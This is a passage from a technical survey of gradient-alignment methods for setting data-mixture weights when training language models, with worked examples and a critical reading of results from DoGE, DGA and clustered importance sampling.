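Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set*, measured how this bias affects the choice of single examples for fine-tuning. At each step they drew 128 examples and kept up to 64 whose weighted gradient best matched a target gradient estimated from the same 128. When each example's own gradient counted towards its target, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 53.7% on four tasks, below the 54.2% from training on all 128. Leaving out the example's own gradient raised the average to 56.5%. When they swapped 20% of the responses for answers to other prompts, GradMatch, an older method that keeps the self-products, picked swapped responses 27.5% of the time, compared with 3.6% for their corrected method. The algebra is the same for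 whole sources, but they did not test pre-training. Their correction also assumes independent examples, so near-copies within a batch bring back part of the bias, which is another reason to remove duplicates first.

In DoGE, Fan and colleagues avoid this bias by computing the summed gradient on a separate batch, spread evenly over all sources. The bias remains in R&B, where Ge, Huang and colleagues (2025) add up each source's gradients over a round of training steps and compute each diagonal entry as the inner product of a sum with itself. Sources with lower weights contribute fewer examples to a round, so if all sources have equal gradient variance, the bias is largest for those with the lowest weights.

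Even without the bias, the estimate varies from batch to batch, by an amount that depends on how the noise spreads over the parameters. If the noise in the example above spreads evenly over $D$ directions, including that of the true gradient, the estimate from two separate batches has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{24/D}$. This is 1 for 24 directions, as large as the quantity being estimated, and 0.1 for 2,400. Individual batches can be much further off, because gradient noise in language models is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few examples have extremely large gradients. *PRISM* (2026) lists this among the known distortions of raw inner products.

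When the target is outside the corpus, there is no self-product, but the target gradient is still noisy, and one bad target batch distorts the scores of all sources at once. *OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), which selects pre-training text at every step, estimates the target gradient from only eight sequences. It therefore samples text at random, with probabilities that rise with the score, rather than always taking the highest-scoring text, to limit the influence of any one target batch.

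### Inner product or cosine similarity

Suppose the target gradient is $(1, 0)$, the gradient of Books is $(2, 0)$ and that of GitHub is $(3, 4)$. GitHub has the larger inner product with the target gradient (3 versus 2), but Books has the larger cosine similarity (1 versus 0.6). The inner product ranks the two sources correctly for a single small step. However, the larger component of the GitHub step is orthogonal to the target gradient, and it affects the target loss only through the curvature term.

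The choice therefore depends on whether a long gradient is a good sign. It can have at least four causes:

- **Unlearnt material.** This is how Fan and colleagues interpret it, and it is the case in which extra weight makes sense.
- **Noise.** A small batch lengthens the measured gradient, as shown above. Choosing the 64 examples with the longest gradients gave Chen, Luo and colleagues an average of 52.7% on Llama-3.1-8B, almost the same as choosing 64 at random (52.6%).
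- **Sequence length.** If the loss is a sum over tokens, long texts produce long gradients. *Learn More, Forget Less* (2025) averages over tokens to remove this effect. Averaging can tip the balance the other way, because a short text averages out less of its noise. Sequences of one fixed length, such as the 512 tokens in DoGE, avoid most of the problem.
- **Token entropy.** Some text is unpredictable however well a model has learnt it. Suppose that four continuations are equally likely and the model already gives each a probability of 0.25. The gradient with respect to the model's output scores still has a squared length of $0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$ on every example, although its average over the four outcomes is exactly zero. All of the measured length is noise, and there is nothing left to learn.

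Cosine similarity removes the advantage of long gradients, but noise biases it downwards. Suppose two sources have a true cosine of 0.8, and each has the squared length, variance and batch size of the earlier example. The measured inner product still averages 0.8, but each measured squared length averages 5, so the measured cosine is about $0.8/5 = 0.16$. Independent batches do not fix this, because noise still inflates the measured lengths. A low cosine between two sources may therefore only mean that the batches were small. Comparing two batches from the same source can show this bias. In this example their cosine is about 0.2 instead of 1, and dividing 0.16 by 0.2 recovers the true 0.8.

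Cosine similarity thus tends to favour sources with consistent gradients, while the inner product favours those with long gradients. If noise differs greatly between sources, the corrected inner product seems the safer choice for plain gradient descent, since it removes only the spurious differences in length. Ge and colleagues divide all the scores by one common number before turning them into weights. Unlike taking cosines, this sets the overall scale without changing the ratios between scores, so a source with a long gradient keeps its proportional lead.

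### Using only some of the layers

For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, one gradient takes 6 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, and seven take 42. The full inner product is the sum of the inner products within each layer, so the simplest way to save memory is to leave some layers out.

Fan and colleagues tested this on their 82-million-parameter proxy model, which has 76 modules (blocks of parameters). For each module, they compared the summed gradients of the examples in the batch with how far the module's parameters moved during the first 1,000 steps. They call this score the cancellation effect, since gradients from different examples can cancel each other out. They then restarted the proxy model, computed the alignment scores from selected modules only, and trained 124-million-parameter models on the resulting mixtures.

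| Modules used for scoring | Scoring computation saved | Weight on C4 and CommonCrawl | Average perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 76 | none | 48% | 18.066 |
| 30 with the highest cancellation score | 97.5% | 54% | 18.067 |
| 10 with the highest | 99.9% | 67% | 18.359 |
| 50 with the lowest | 24.4% | 39% | 18.151 |
| 30 with the lowest | 42.8% | 26% | 18.442 |
| 10 with the lowest | 66.9% | 21% | 18.848 |
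| No scoring (uniform baseline) | – | 29% | 18.566 |

Thirty well-chosen modules match the full gradient on average perplexity with 2.5% of the scoring compute, but perplexity on C4 improved from 49.9 to 48.4 while perplexity on Wikipedia worsened from 13.6 to 14.5. With ten modules, Wikipedia perplexity reached 16.3, worse than the 14.0 obtained with uniform weights. The choice of layers therefore changes which sources appear helpful. Larger batches would not correct this, because gradient alignment in the omitted layers may differ from alignment in the layers that remain.

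Ge and colleagues use only the final layer and reuse gradients from ordinary training, so their method adds about 0.01% to the computation. The output layer is practical to use because its gradient is available before the error travels back through the rest of the network. Chen, Luo and colleagues tested a version of their method that scores examples using a compressed output-layer gradient and back-propagates only the chosen half. It ran 17% faster than ordinary training on the full batch and kept 72% of the accuracy gain.

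### Random projection

Random projection keeps all the layers but compresses each gradient into a short list of numbers, called a sketch. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues use a variant named CountSketch, which works as follows:

1. Assign every gradient entry at random to one of $m$ buckets, and give it a random sign, plus or minus. Use the same assignment for all gradients.
2. Add up the signed entries in each bucket. The $m$ totals are the sketch.
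3. Take the inner product of two sketches.

Matching entries of the two gradients have the same sign, which cancels when they are multiplied, so their products add up to the true inner product. Products of unrelated entries that share a bucket have random signs and average to zero. The estimate is therefore unbiased, with a typical error of about $\lVert a \rVert \lVert b \rVert / \sqrt{m}$ for gradients $a$ and $b$ that are not closely aligned.

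Wang, Ouyang and colleagues set $m$ to 8,192. The largest weight matrix in their 1.5-billion-parameter model has 10.24 million entries, so projection cuts the number of entries in its gradient by a factor of 1,250. The typical error in the cosine is $1/\sqrt{8192} \approx 0.011$, which is harmless when the measured cosine is 0.3 but can reverse the sign when it is 0.01. Small batches make the problem worse because they lengthen the measured gradients without increasing the inner product. In the earlier example, where noise cut a cosine of 0.8 to 0.16, projection adds an error of roughly 7% to the inner product.

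Their benchmark results provide little evidence of how much projection reduces accuracy, because they turned projection off by default in their training runs. In *Filter-then-Weight*, Wang, Baghershahi and colleagues (2026) report one way projection can do harm. Algorithms that refit all the weights each time they add an example tended to fit the combined noise from sampling, projection and small target batches. Wang and colleagues got more stable results by giving examples equal weights during selection and fitting the weights once at the end.

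### Inner products without gradients: the ghost technique

The ghost technique computes inner products between the gradients of single examples without ever forming those gradients. It relies on the structure of linear layers, which hold most of a language model's parameters. Such a layer multiplies its input $a$ by a weight matrix. Back-propagation, the procedure that computes gradients, works backwards through the network and produces an error vector $b$ for the layer, which describes how the loss would respond to changes in its output. For one token, the gradient of the weight matrix is the outer product of $a$ and $b$, the table of all products of an entry of $a$ with an entry of $b$. The inner product of two such tables simplifies to

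$$\langle a_1 \otimes b_1,\; a_2 \otimes b_2 \rangle = (a_1 \cdot a_2)\,(b_1 \cdot b_2)$$

For instance, let $a_1 = (1, 2)$, $b_1 = (3, 1)$, $a_2 = (2, 1)$ and $b_2 = (1, -1)$. The two gradients have entries $3, 1, 6, 2$ and $2, -2, 1, -1$, and their inner product is $6 - 2 + 6 - 2 = 8$. The shortcut gives the same result, $(a_1 \cdot a_2)(b_1 \cdot b_2) = 4 \times 2 = 8$. In a layer with 1,600 inputs and 6,400 outputs, the shortcut replaces 10.24 million products with 8,000.

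The gradient of a text of $T$ tokens is a sum over its positions, so the shortcut has to compare every position in one text with every position in the other. This produces two $T \times T$ tables, one for the inputs and one for the errors, and the inner product is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, note that this saves memory only if $2T^2$ is smaller than the number of entries in the weight matrix. For the layer above, texts of 512 tokens need about a twentieth of the memory of a full gradient, while texts of 4,096 tokens need more than three times as much. The OPUS method limits computation by scoring only 512 tokens of each sequence, about 8% of the 6,144 tokens in each sequence its 1.5-billion-parameter model trains on.

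Wang, Mittal and colleagues put the target example into the same batch as the training examples. A single backward pass then supplies every input and error vector, which they reuse to update the parameters. When they trained GPT-2 small on the Pile (16 sources after they removed copyrighted text), this method took almost the same time as ordinary training and was more than 30 times faster than computing each example's gradient separately. According to *Minibatch Selection for Language Models via Partition Matroid Constrained Gradient Matching* (2026), GREATS, a method for choosing fine-tuning examples, uses the same shortcut to select examples and train on them in one pass. OPUS combines the shortcut with CountSketch and needs 4.7% extra computation.

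The technique is exact, apart from rounding, on the layers it covers. It needs a batch large enough to hold all the examples being compared. If that batch doesn't fit in memory and has to be split, extra backward passes slow the technique down. Wang, Mittal and colleagues derived it for plain gradient descent, so it does not directly include Adam's rescaling.

A developer with seven sources would not need the ghost technique, because they could compute seven average gradients instead. The technique's advantage is that it gives the inner product of every pair of examples. Averaging these products over the pairs for two sources gives an entry of the alignment matrix, and leaving out each example's product with itself corrects the diagonal without extra computation.

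### Refreshing and smoothing the estimates

DoGE and OPUS recompute their scores at every training step, R&B once per round, and some methods in the survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) do so only after a full pass through the data. How long an estimate stays useful depends on the stage of training. Wang, Mittal and colleagues tracked how much each source in the Pile contributed to predicting a mathematical text over the first 10,000 steps. General web pages helped for the first few steps and soon became harmful, then their contribution settled near zero. Contributions changed quickly at first and stabilised later, which suggests updating scores often early in training and less often afterwards.

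Averaging frequent estimates also reduces scatter. The average of 100 independent estimates has a tenth of the standard deviation of a single estimate. A running average that keeps 90% of its old value at each step is about as precise as the average of 19 independent estimates, but it lags by nine steps on average. This lag hurt performance in the experiments of Chen, Luo and colleagues, where using the optimiser's running average of past gradients as the target gave 55.3%, compared with 56.5% for a fresh target from the current batch.

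Averaging scores does not reduce the bias on the diagonal. In the example with a true value of 1, the average of 100 same-batch estimates is still about 5. Averaging the gradients before multiplying them, as R&B does within each round, acts like using a larger batch. With 64 examples per step over 100 steps, the expected value falls to $1 + 256/6400 = 1.04$, provided that the true gradient stays constant. If the true gradient changes direction during the round, the averaged gradient becomes shorter and does not match the gradient at any single point in training.

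## Learning fixed weights with a small model: DoGE

An alignment score ranks the sources at one moment in the training of one model, but a developer about to train a large model needs one set of mixture weights for the whole run. DoGE, short for Domain Reweighting with Generalization Estimation, turns these scores into weights by training a small proxy model. It updates the weights at every step of the proxy's training and averages them at the end. Fan and colleagues presented the method at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, and researchers have since used it as a standard baseline.

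### The two-level problem

Choosing mixture weights involves one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem is to train a model on a given mixture. The outer problem is to find the mixture whose trained model has the lowest target loss. If the target is all the sources together, the full problem is

$$\min_{\alpha}\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} L_i\big(\theta^*(\alpha)\big) \qquad \text{where} \qquad \theta^*(\alpha) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i L_i(\theta)$$

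If this problem is taken literally, uniform weights are already a solution. This follows from Fan, Grangier and Ablin's result about targets that are mixtures of the sources. *TANDEM* (2026), which proposes a rival method, proves this case. The proof requires the loss on training text to equal the loss on unseen text, which is roughly true when a model reads each text only once.

Learnt weights can therefore beat the uniform baseline on this target only for reasons that the formula leaves out. Training may stop long before the loss reaches its minimum, which favours a mixture that lowers the loss faster. Or a small source may repeat so often that the model memorises it. If the target lies outside the corpus, the uniform mixture has no such guarantee, and choosing the weights well can help much more.

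Fan and colleagues simplify the full problem by replacing the fully trained model with the proxy model after one more training step. They then look for the weights that would lower the target loss most in that step. Maximizing only the first-order estimate of this decrease, $\eta \sum_j \alpha_j s_j$, would put all the weight on the source with the highest score $s_j$.

### The multiplicative update

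To prevent this, Fan and colleagues charge a price for moving away from the previous weights:

$$\alpha^{(t)} = \arg\min_{\alpha} \left[ -\eta_t \sum_{j} \alpha_j s_j^{(t)} + \mu \sum_{j} \alpha_j \ln \frac{\alpha_j}{\alpha_j^{(t-1)}} \right]$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if the weights stay the same. The regularisation constant $\mu$ determines how strong the penalty is for changing the weights.

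Because the weights must sum to one, the solution is the point where the derivative of the bracket is the same for every weight. This gives

$$\ln \alpha_j^{(t)} = \ln \alpha_j^{(t-1)} + \frac{\eta_t\, s_j^{(t)}}{\mu} + \text{constant}$$

and therefore

$$\alpha_j^{(t)} = \frac{\alpha_j^{(t-1)} \exp\big(\eta_t s_j^{(t)}/\mu\big)}{\sum_{i} \alpha_i^{(t-1)} \exp\big(\eta_t s_i^{(t)}/\mu\big)}$$

This multiplicative-weights update, a form of mirror descent, multiplies each weight by a factor that grows with its source's score, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding the same number to every score multiplies every weight by the same factor. A large $\mu$ keeps the weights nearly fixed, while a very small one makes them jump to a single source again.

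The more convincing reason for the penalty appears in an earlier version of the paper, where Fan and colleagues write that the solution without it was too sensitive to noisy gradients. In the published version, they describe the penalty as an estimate of the remainder that the first-order approximation neglects. That is hard to defend, because the remainder depends on the curvature of the loss and the penalty depends only on the weights.

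Applying the rule repeatedly from equal weights gives

$$\alpha_j^{(t)} \propto \exp\left( \frac{1}{\mu} \sum_{\tau \le t} \eta_\tau\, s_j^{(\tau)} \right)$$

The exponent sums the learning rate times the inner product over the run, much like TracIn. A source's weight at step 5,000 therefore depends on all its scores up to then, and a source that scored well early keeps its lead until the other sources' totals catch up. Summing also averages out much of the random error in the scores, but not a bias on the diagonal.

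### One update by hand

Suppose three sources, A, B and C, have this alignment matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the target is all three sources together, each source's score is the sum of its row. The update starts from equal weights of 0.33, with $\eta/\mu = 0.5$. The last two columns repeat the calculation but leave out each source's product with itself.

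| Source | Score | exp(0.5 × score) | New weight | Score without own product | New weight without own product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 12.18 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.51 |
| B | 2 | 2.72 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.31 |
| C | 0 | 1.00 | 0.06 | −1 | 0.19 |

The ranking stays the same whether or not a source's own product is included, but the size of the shift changes. Source A gains 0.43 with its own product and 0.17 without it, so about 60% of its gain comes from the length of its gradient rather than from helping B and C. Fan and colleagues list this as a weakness in the earlier version of the paper.

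A second update with the same scores would bring A's weight to 0.95, so a factor of 0.5 is far too large for a run of thousands of steps. In practice, the ratio of $\eta$ to $\mu$ has to be chosen to fit the size of the scores.

Now suppose that C is a target outside the training mixture, which contains only A and B. The scores are the inner products with C's gradient, 0 for A and −1 for B, and one update from equal weights gives A a weight of 0.62 and B 0.38. Neither score is positive, so neither source is expected to help C. But the weights must sum to one, so DoGE can only shift them towards the less harmful source, and a reader can't tell from the weights that the corpus contains nothing useful for C.

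### From the proxy run to the large model

The proxy model starts with equal weights. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Draw an equally large batch from every source and compute the gradient on each.
2. Compute the target gradient on another batch. If the target is all the sources together, this batch covers them evenly. If the target is an outside source, the batch comes from that source.
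3. Take the inner product of every source gradient with the target gradient.
4. Update the weights with the multiplicative rule.
5. Multiply each source gradient by its new weight, add them up, and move the proxy's parameters against the sum.

The outside target supplies gradients for comparison, but the proxy never trains on it. After the run, DoGE averages the weights over all steps. The developer discards the proxy and trains the large model from scratch, sampling examples according to these averages.

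The one-step derivation gives the best weights for each moment, but it does not justify averaging them, because the average need not be the best fixed mixture. Averaging does have some theoretical support. Das, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Less is More* that averaged weights approach the best mixture if every source's loss is strongly convex (curved upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction), but only when each weight update takes many training steps into account.

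Das and colleagues show that, with one-step updates, the same rule can fail on a problem with a single parameter. The target loss is $\theta^2/2$. Source 1 has the same loss, and source 2 has the loss $(\theta-1)^2/2$, so all the weight should go to source 1. If training starts at $\theta = -10$, the target gradient is −10 and the source gradients are −10 and −11, which gives scores of 100 and 110. Source 2 scores higher because its minimum is further away, which makes its gradient larger, and this remains true as long as $\theta$ is negative. They prove that if training starts far enough away, the weight of source 1 goes to zero.

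Taking more training steps per weight update (a longer horizon) fixes this. In their analysis, the best number of steps grows with the logarithm of the length of the run if the gradients are exact, and roughly with its square root if they are noisy. They also trained a small network on handwritten digits from three sources, one plain, one rotated and one mislabelled, with rotated digits as the target. Short horizons gave the rotated source too little weight, and very long ones also did badly because they left time for only a few weight updates. Language-model losses are not convex, so these results do not prove that DoGE picks poor weights in pre-training.

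### Results with all seven sources as the target

Fan and colleagues ran DoGE on SlimPajama, training a proxy model of 82 million parameters for 10,000 steps. They then used the resulting domain weights to train models of 124, 210 and 684 million parameters. These experiments were small even for their time. The largest model trained for about 20,000 steps of 128 sequences, or 1.3 billion tokens, which is only about two tokens per parameter.

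The table compares that model with one of the same size trained on uniform weights, under which every source gets 14.3%:

| Source | Learnt weight | Perplexity, uniform | Perplexity, DoGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 26.9% | 49.07 | 42.56 |
| CommonCrawl | 21.4% | 45.90 | 40.43 |
| StackExchange | 16.6% | 8.63 | 8.33 |
| Wikipedia | 14.8% | 12.05 | 11.44 |
| arXiv | 8.8% | 8.11 | 8.21 |
| GitHub | 7.0% | 3.94 | 4.11 |
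| Books | 4.5% | 44.99 | 44.57 |
| Average | – | 16.53 | 15.81 |

The drop in average perplexity corresponds to a reduction of 0.045 in the mean loss. The reduction was 0.027 for the 124-million-parameter model and 0.033 for the 210-million-parameter one, so it grew with model size within this narrow range. Performance on GitHub and arXiv, whose weights DoGE reduced, got slightly worse.

The weight for Books fell to less than a third of the uniform share, yet perplexity on Books still improved a little, though it hardly changed at the two smaller sizes. Other sources, probably web text, must have made up for the reduced book data. Gradient alignment is supposed to detect this kind of transfer.

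Most of the improvement was on web text, though. C4 and CommonCrawl, which both consist of web pages, together account for 86% of the net fall in loss. The target therefore counts web text twice, and training on either source helps with the other. DoGE raised their combined weight from 29% to 48%. A developer who knew what the sources contained might have done the same by hand, but Fan and colleagues did not test a hand-chosen mixture with about half its weight on web text. They compared DoGE with uniform weights and with an earlier method, from *DoReMi* by Xie, Pham and colleagues, that also uses small models to find weights. DoReMi reached 17.17, or 16.12 with five times as many steps for its small models.

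The result also fits the argument about the two-level problem. Uniform weights are optimal for this target once training has converged, but training here stopped before that point, at two tokens per parameter. The experiment supports the claim that DoGE's weights reduce the average loss faster. It provides little evidence about whether the advantage would last through a much longer run on fresh text.

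On six multiple-choice tests of reasoning, with five solved examples in each prompt, mean accuracy rose from 50.59% to 52.29%. This is weaker evidence than the perplexities. Nearly all of the gain comes from three tests. COPA, on cause and effect, rose by 4 points, or four questions out of a hundred. SciQ, on school science, rose by 3.2 points. LogiQA, on logic, rose by 2.3 points to 25.5%, but guessing among its four options would give 25%. WiC, on word meanings, remained unchanged at the level of guessing.

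The weights were almost the same across three random seeds. Weights from a 60-million-parameter proxy differed from those of the 82-million-parameter proxy by an average of 1.5 percentage points per source, and weights from a 124-million-parameter proxy differed by 0.5. These small differences are encouraging for using a small proxy, but the three sizes span only a factor of two, and Fan and colleagues did not train new large models with the slightly different weights.

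In a later independent comparison, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024, *Aioli*) found that DoGE beat the uniform baseline in only one of six settings.

### Results for a held-out source or language

The gains were much larger when Fan and colleagues took one source out of the training mixture and made it the target. DoGE had 50 million tokens from the target for computing gradients and 2 billion tokens from each of the other six sources. The models had 124 million parameters. The third column of figures is for a model that also trained on the target, as one of seven equal sources.

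| Target | Uniform, six sources | DoGE, six sources | Uniform, target included | Largest weights from DoGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 89.56 | 63.96 | 70.69 | CommonCrawl 72% |
| CommonCrawl | 81.65 | 57.77 | 67.06 | C4 67% |
| Books | 82.57 | 63.89 | 66.43 | CommonCrawl 35%, C4 34% |
| GitHub | 6.68 | 5.09 | 4.97 | StackExchange 69% |
| StackExchange | 16.94 | 14.77 | 11.26 | GitHub 64% |
| arXiv | 18.92 | 16.70 | 9.78 | StackExchange 37% |
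| Wikipedia | 58.04 | 53.87 | 17.61 | CommonCrawl 25%, StackExchange 20%, C4 20% |

For C4, the loss fell by 0.34, more than seven times the gain with all sources as the target. As a person would expect, DoGE paired C4 with CommonCrawl, and GitHub with StackExchange, which contains a lot of code. For C4, CommonCrawl and Books, the learnt mixture beat the uniform mixture that included the target.

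Reweighting the other sources helped only a little on Wikipedia. None of them closely resembles it, and DoGE spread its weight widely. Perplexity fell from 58.04 to 53.87, compared with 17.61 for the model trained on some Wikipedia text. In the earlier version of the paper, which computed the scores from ten parameter matrices, an 82-million-parameter model did slightly worse on Wikipedia with DoGE's weights than with uniform ones (51.4 against 50.9).

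A developer with a little target data would usually train on it too. After 1,000 further steps on Wikipedia alone, the model first trained with uniform weights reached 18.38 and the one trained on DoGE's mixture reached 17.71, so most of the earlier difference had disappeared. When C4 was the target, DoGE's model stayed well ahead, at 56.91 against 71.24. Weighting the sources well therefore helped most where the corpus already contained a close substitute for the target.

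The learnt weights are not symmetric, although the alignment matrix is. StackExchange got 37% of the weight when arXiv was the target, but arXiv got under 10% when StackExchange was the target. A source's weight depends on how it compares with the other sources available, and GitHub matches StackExchange better than arXiv does. The two figures also come from different proxy runs. It can therefore be misleading to read a learnt weight as a measure of similarity between two sources.

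Fan and colleagues repeated the experiment with languages, using Wikipedia articles in English, German, French, Spanish and Russian as the sources and Catalan or Dutch as the target. In both cases, the loss on the target fell faster than with uniform weights. For Catalan, Spanish got 52% of the weight and French 34%, which matches the close relationship between the three languages. The result for Dutch is less clear, because German got 27% and English 26%, a gap well within German's standard error of about four points. Spanish (20%) and French (18%) stayed near the uniform share of 20%, and only Russian, at 10%, fell far below it. These weights are averages over only two random seeds.

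### The proxy model and the changing weights

At every step, DoGE gave the proxy the weights that were supposed to lower its average loss the most, and the proxy's run is the only one to which the theory applies directly. Yet the proxy had higher perplexity than an ordinary 82-million-parameter model trained with DoGE's averaged weights, and even than one trained with uniform weights.

Fan and colleagues note that the small models in DoReMi have the same problem. One plausible cause is that the proxy reads equal amounts from every source and uses the weights only to rescale the gradients. A seventh of its text comes from C4 however high C4's weight is, and a large weight makes the proxy move further on the same few examples. With DoGE's final weights and equal noise in every source, this makes the noise within sources about 28% larger than if the examples were drawn in proportion to the weights.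 The proxy would then get the same text as a uniform run but take noisier steps. If that is the whole explanation, the averaged weights may still be sound. But short-sighted updates could also cause the poor result, and the experiments do not separate the two causes.

The weights also changed considerably during the proxy's run. DoGE gave more weight to arXiv and StackExchange early on, then shifted towards C4, CommonCrawl and Wikipedia. The weights for GitHub and Books stayed low throughout. This looks like a curriculum that moves from narrow, repetitive text to varied text, but averaging the weights over the run discards that order.

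To test whether keeping the order of the proxy's weights helped, Fan and colleagues divided its 10,000 steps into stages, averaged the weights within each stage, and trained a 124-million-parameter model on the resulting sequence of mixtures. The expected amount of text from each source was the same as with the overall average, so only the order differed. Two or three stages gave about the same average perplexity as fixed weights, with slightly better results on C4 and CommonCrawl and worse results on arXiv and GitHub. With ten stages of 1,000 steps each, the model became much worse on every source.

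## Changing the mixture during training

DoGE's staged schedules took weights from a small model and applied them to a larger one, which may learn its sources at a different pace. Online weighting avoids this mismatch by measuring gradient alignment on the larger model itself and adjusting the mixture as that model trains. This needs no proxy model or second run, but computing the extra gradients slows down the full-scale run instead of a small proxy run.

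### Dynamic Gradient Alignment

Fan, Grangier and Ablin designed Dynamic Gradient Alignment (DGA) for developers who have a small set of examples of the target task, too few to train on without overfitting. The model trains on a large general corpus, and the examples only steer the mixture. DGA repeats this cycle:

1. Train in the ordinary way for $T_r$ steps, drawing every batch according to the current smoothed weights $\bar\alpha$.
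2. Draw one batch from each source and one from the target examples, and compute the gradient on each.
3. Take the inner product $a_j$ of each source's gradient with the target gradient.
4. Update the weights $\alpha$ with the multiplicative rule that DoGE also uses.
5. Move the smoothed weights a small part of the way towards the new ones.

The multiplicative rule gives each source a factor of $e^{\gamma a_j}$, where the constant $\gamma$ sets how strongly the weights react to the scores. Anyone implementing DGA from the paper's pseudocode should note that it has a minus sign in the exponent, which would reward conflict with the target. The equation in the paper's text has the correct sign. The smoothed weights then follow at a speed set by $\beta$:

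$$\bar\alpha \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,\bar\alpha + \beta\,\alpha$$

Unlike DoGE's proxy run, DGA draws examples in proportion to the weights, so between updates it is ordinary pre-training on a mixture.

### The cost of the extra gradients

Each update needs $k+1$ gradients, one for each source and one for the target. If every batch has the same size, the average cost of a training step, relative to ordinary training, is

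$$1 + \frac{k+1}{T_r}$$

With 64 sources and an update every 100 steps, computation increases by a factor of $1 + 65/100 = 1.65$. Updating every 1,000 steps lowers the factor to 1.065, but the weights are then based on older measurements. With SlimPajama's seven sources, the factor is only 1.08 even with updates every 100 steps.

Fan, Grangier and Ablin describe the overhead as minimal, which is fair for the two settings that need less computation. However, their experiments with limited data used 64 sources and an update every 100 steps. By their formula, a run with fixed weights could have trained for 65% more steps with the same computation.

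The memory overhead is smaller. Ordinary training with Adam stores four numbers per parameter: its value, its gradient and two running averages. It also stores activations, the intermediate results that back-propagation needs. DGA processes the sources one at a time, so it only has to store one more number per parameter, for the target gradient. In a model with a billion parameters at 32-bit precision, that adds 4 gigabytes to the 16 that Adam already uses. If the activations take 24 gigabytes, the total rises by 10%, from 40 to 44. The overhead is close to 25% when activations take almost no memory, and it shrinks toward zero as they take more.

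### Why a source loses weight once the model has learnt it

As the model fits a source's text, the loss on that text falls and its gradient usually gets shorter, which lowers the inner product with the target gradient. Suppose the target gradient is $(1, 0)$, source A's gradient is $(4, 0)$ and source B's is $(1, 1)$. The inner product is 4 for A and 1 for B. If A's gradient shrinks to $(0.4, 0)$, its inner product falls to 0.4 and weight starts to move to B. Cosine similarity would still favour A, at 1 against 0.71, because the angle has not changed.

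This feedback limits overfitting on small sources. If a run of 2 billion tokens gives half its weight to a source with 30 million tokens, it goes through that source about 33 times. A fixed mixture keeps sampling the source at the same rate, while DGA shifts weight to other sources once the gradients on the repeated text become small. DGA has to measure these gradients on text from the same limited pool used for training, because fresh text from the source could still produce a large gradient after the model has memorised the pool.

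Without the running average, the correction overshoots. The weights stay the same for $T_r$ steps, so if an update puts nearly all the weight on one small source, the model trains on little else until the next update. By then the model has overfitted that source, the source's score has dropped, and the weight jumps to another one. With $\beta = 0.1$, a source whose unsmoothed weight jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there gets a smoothed weight of 0.10 after one update, 0.19 after two and 0.65 after ten, which is 1,000 steps if the weights update every 100 steps.

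Fan, Grangier and Ablin tested this with models of 125 million parameters. They divided RedPajama-v2, a web corpus of 30 trillion tokens, into 64 clusters of similar text, which served as the sources. The targets were six specialised parts of the Pile, including court opinions, program code and medical papers. They ran each experiment at three data sizes: 30 million tokens per source, 100 million tokens per source, and the full corpus.

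With 30 million tokens per source, DGA without the running average produced several spikes in the target loss that coincided with jumps in the weights, while the smoothed version trained stably. With 100 million tokens per source, both versions adjusted their weights and avoided overfitting. The fixed weights used for comparison, set by importance sampling, led to overfitting at both data sizes. Smoothing did no harm with the full corpus.

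The pattern held for all six targets, so DGA's feedback works when data are scarce. But a developer could also prevent this kind of overfitting by limiting how often a fixed mixture repeats any source. Fan, Grangier and Ablin did not include such a limit in their comparison.

### Importance sampling by clusters

Importance sampling chooses weights by comparing texts, without using gradients. A small language model turns every passage of the general corpus into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar content. An algorithm groups the passages into clusters and assigns each target example to the nearest cluster. A cluster's weight is its share of the target examples. If 60 of 100 target questions fall in a biology cluster, 30 in a chemistry one and 10 in a law one, those clusters get weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the others get zero.

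Grangier, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Task-Adaptive Pretrained Language Models via Clustered Importance Sampling*, justify the method by splitting the target loss by cluster:

$$L_{\text{target}}(\theta) \approx \sum_{c} P(c \mid \text{target})\, L_c(\theta)$$

$P(c \mid \text{target})$ is the share of target examples in cluster $c$, and $L_c$ is the average loss on general text from that cluster. The approximation is exact if, within every cluster, target text and general text have the same distribution. Grangier and colleagues note that in practice the gradients on the two kinds of text only need to be correlated. Importance sampling therefore also relies on gradient alignment, but uses similar content as a proxy instead of measuring alignment directly.

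Smaller clusters make the assumption more plausible. Grangier and colleagues trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens, using half the MMLU questions as the target and the other half as the test. Accuracy was 30.0% without weighting and rose to 31.2% with 64 clusters, 32.6% with 4,096 and 33.4% with about 262,000, but fell to 30.8% with 16.7 million. With that many clusters, the model overfitted the target questions, and its perplexity was lower on them than on the test questions.

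In the same experiment, DoGE with 64 clusters reached 31.0%, about the same as importance sampling with 64. The advantage of importance sampling thus came from finer clusters, which took too much compute for DoGE because it needs a gradient for each one.

DGA addresses two weaknesses of the method. First, the method ignores how much text a cluster contains. When Grangier and colleagues cut the general corpus to 120 billion tokens, the model saw its training examples 22.5 times on average, and the benefit disappeared partway through the run. Second, the method needs enough target examples to estimate the shares. With 285 examples, at most 285 of the 262,000 clusters can have any weight, and closely related clusters may get none.

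### Searching over blends of distributions

Applying DGA directly to 262,000 clusters would multiply the cost of training by more than 2,600 with an update every 100 steps. Fan, Grangier and Ablin therefore reduce the number of weights that DGA has to learn. They take 22 parts of the Pile and use importance sampling to compute each part's distribution over the clusters. The target's own distribution makes 23. DGA then learns how to blend these 23 distributions:

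$$\alpha_{\text{clusters}} = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + \dots + w_{23}\, p_{23}$$

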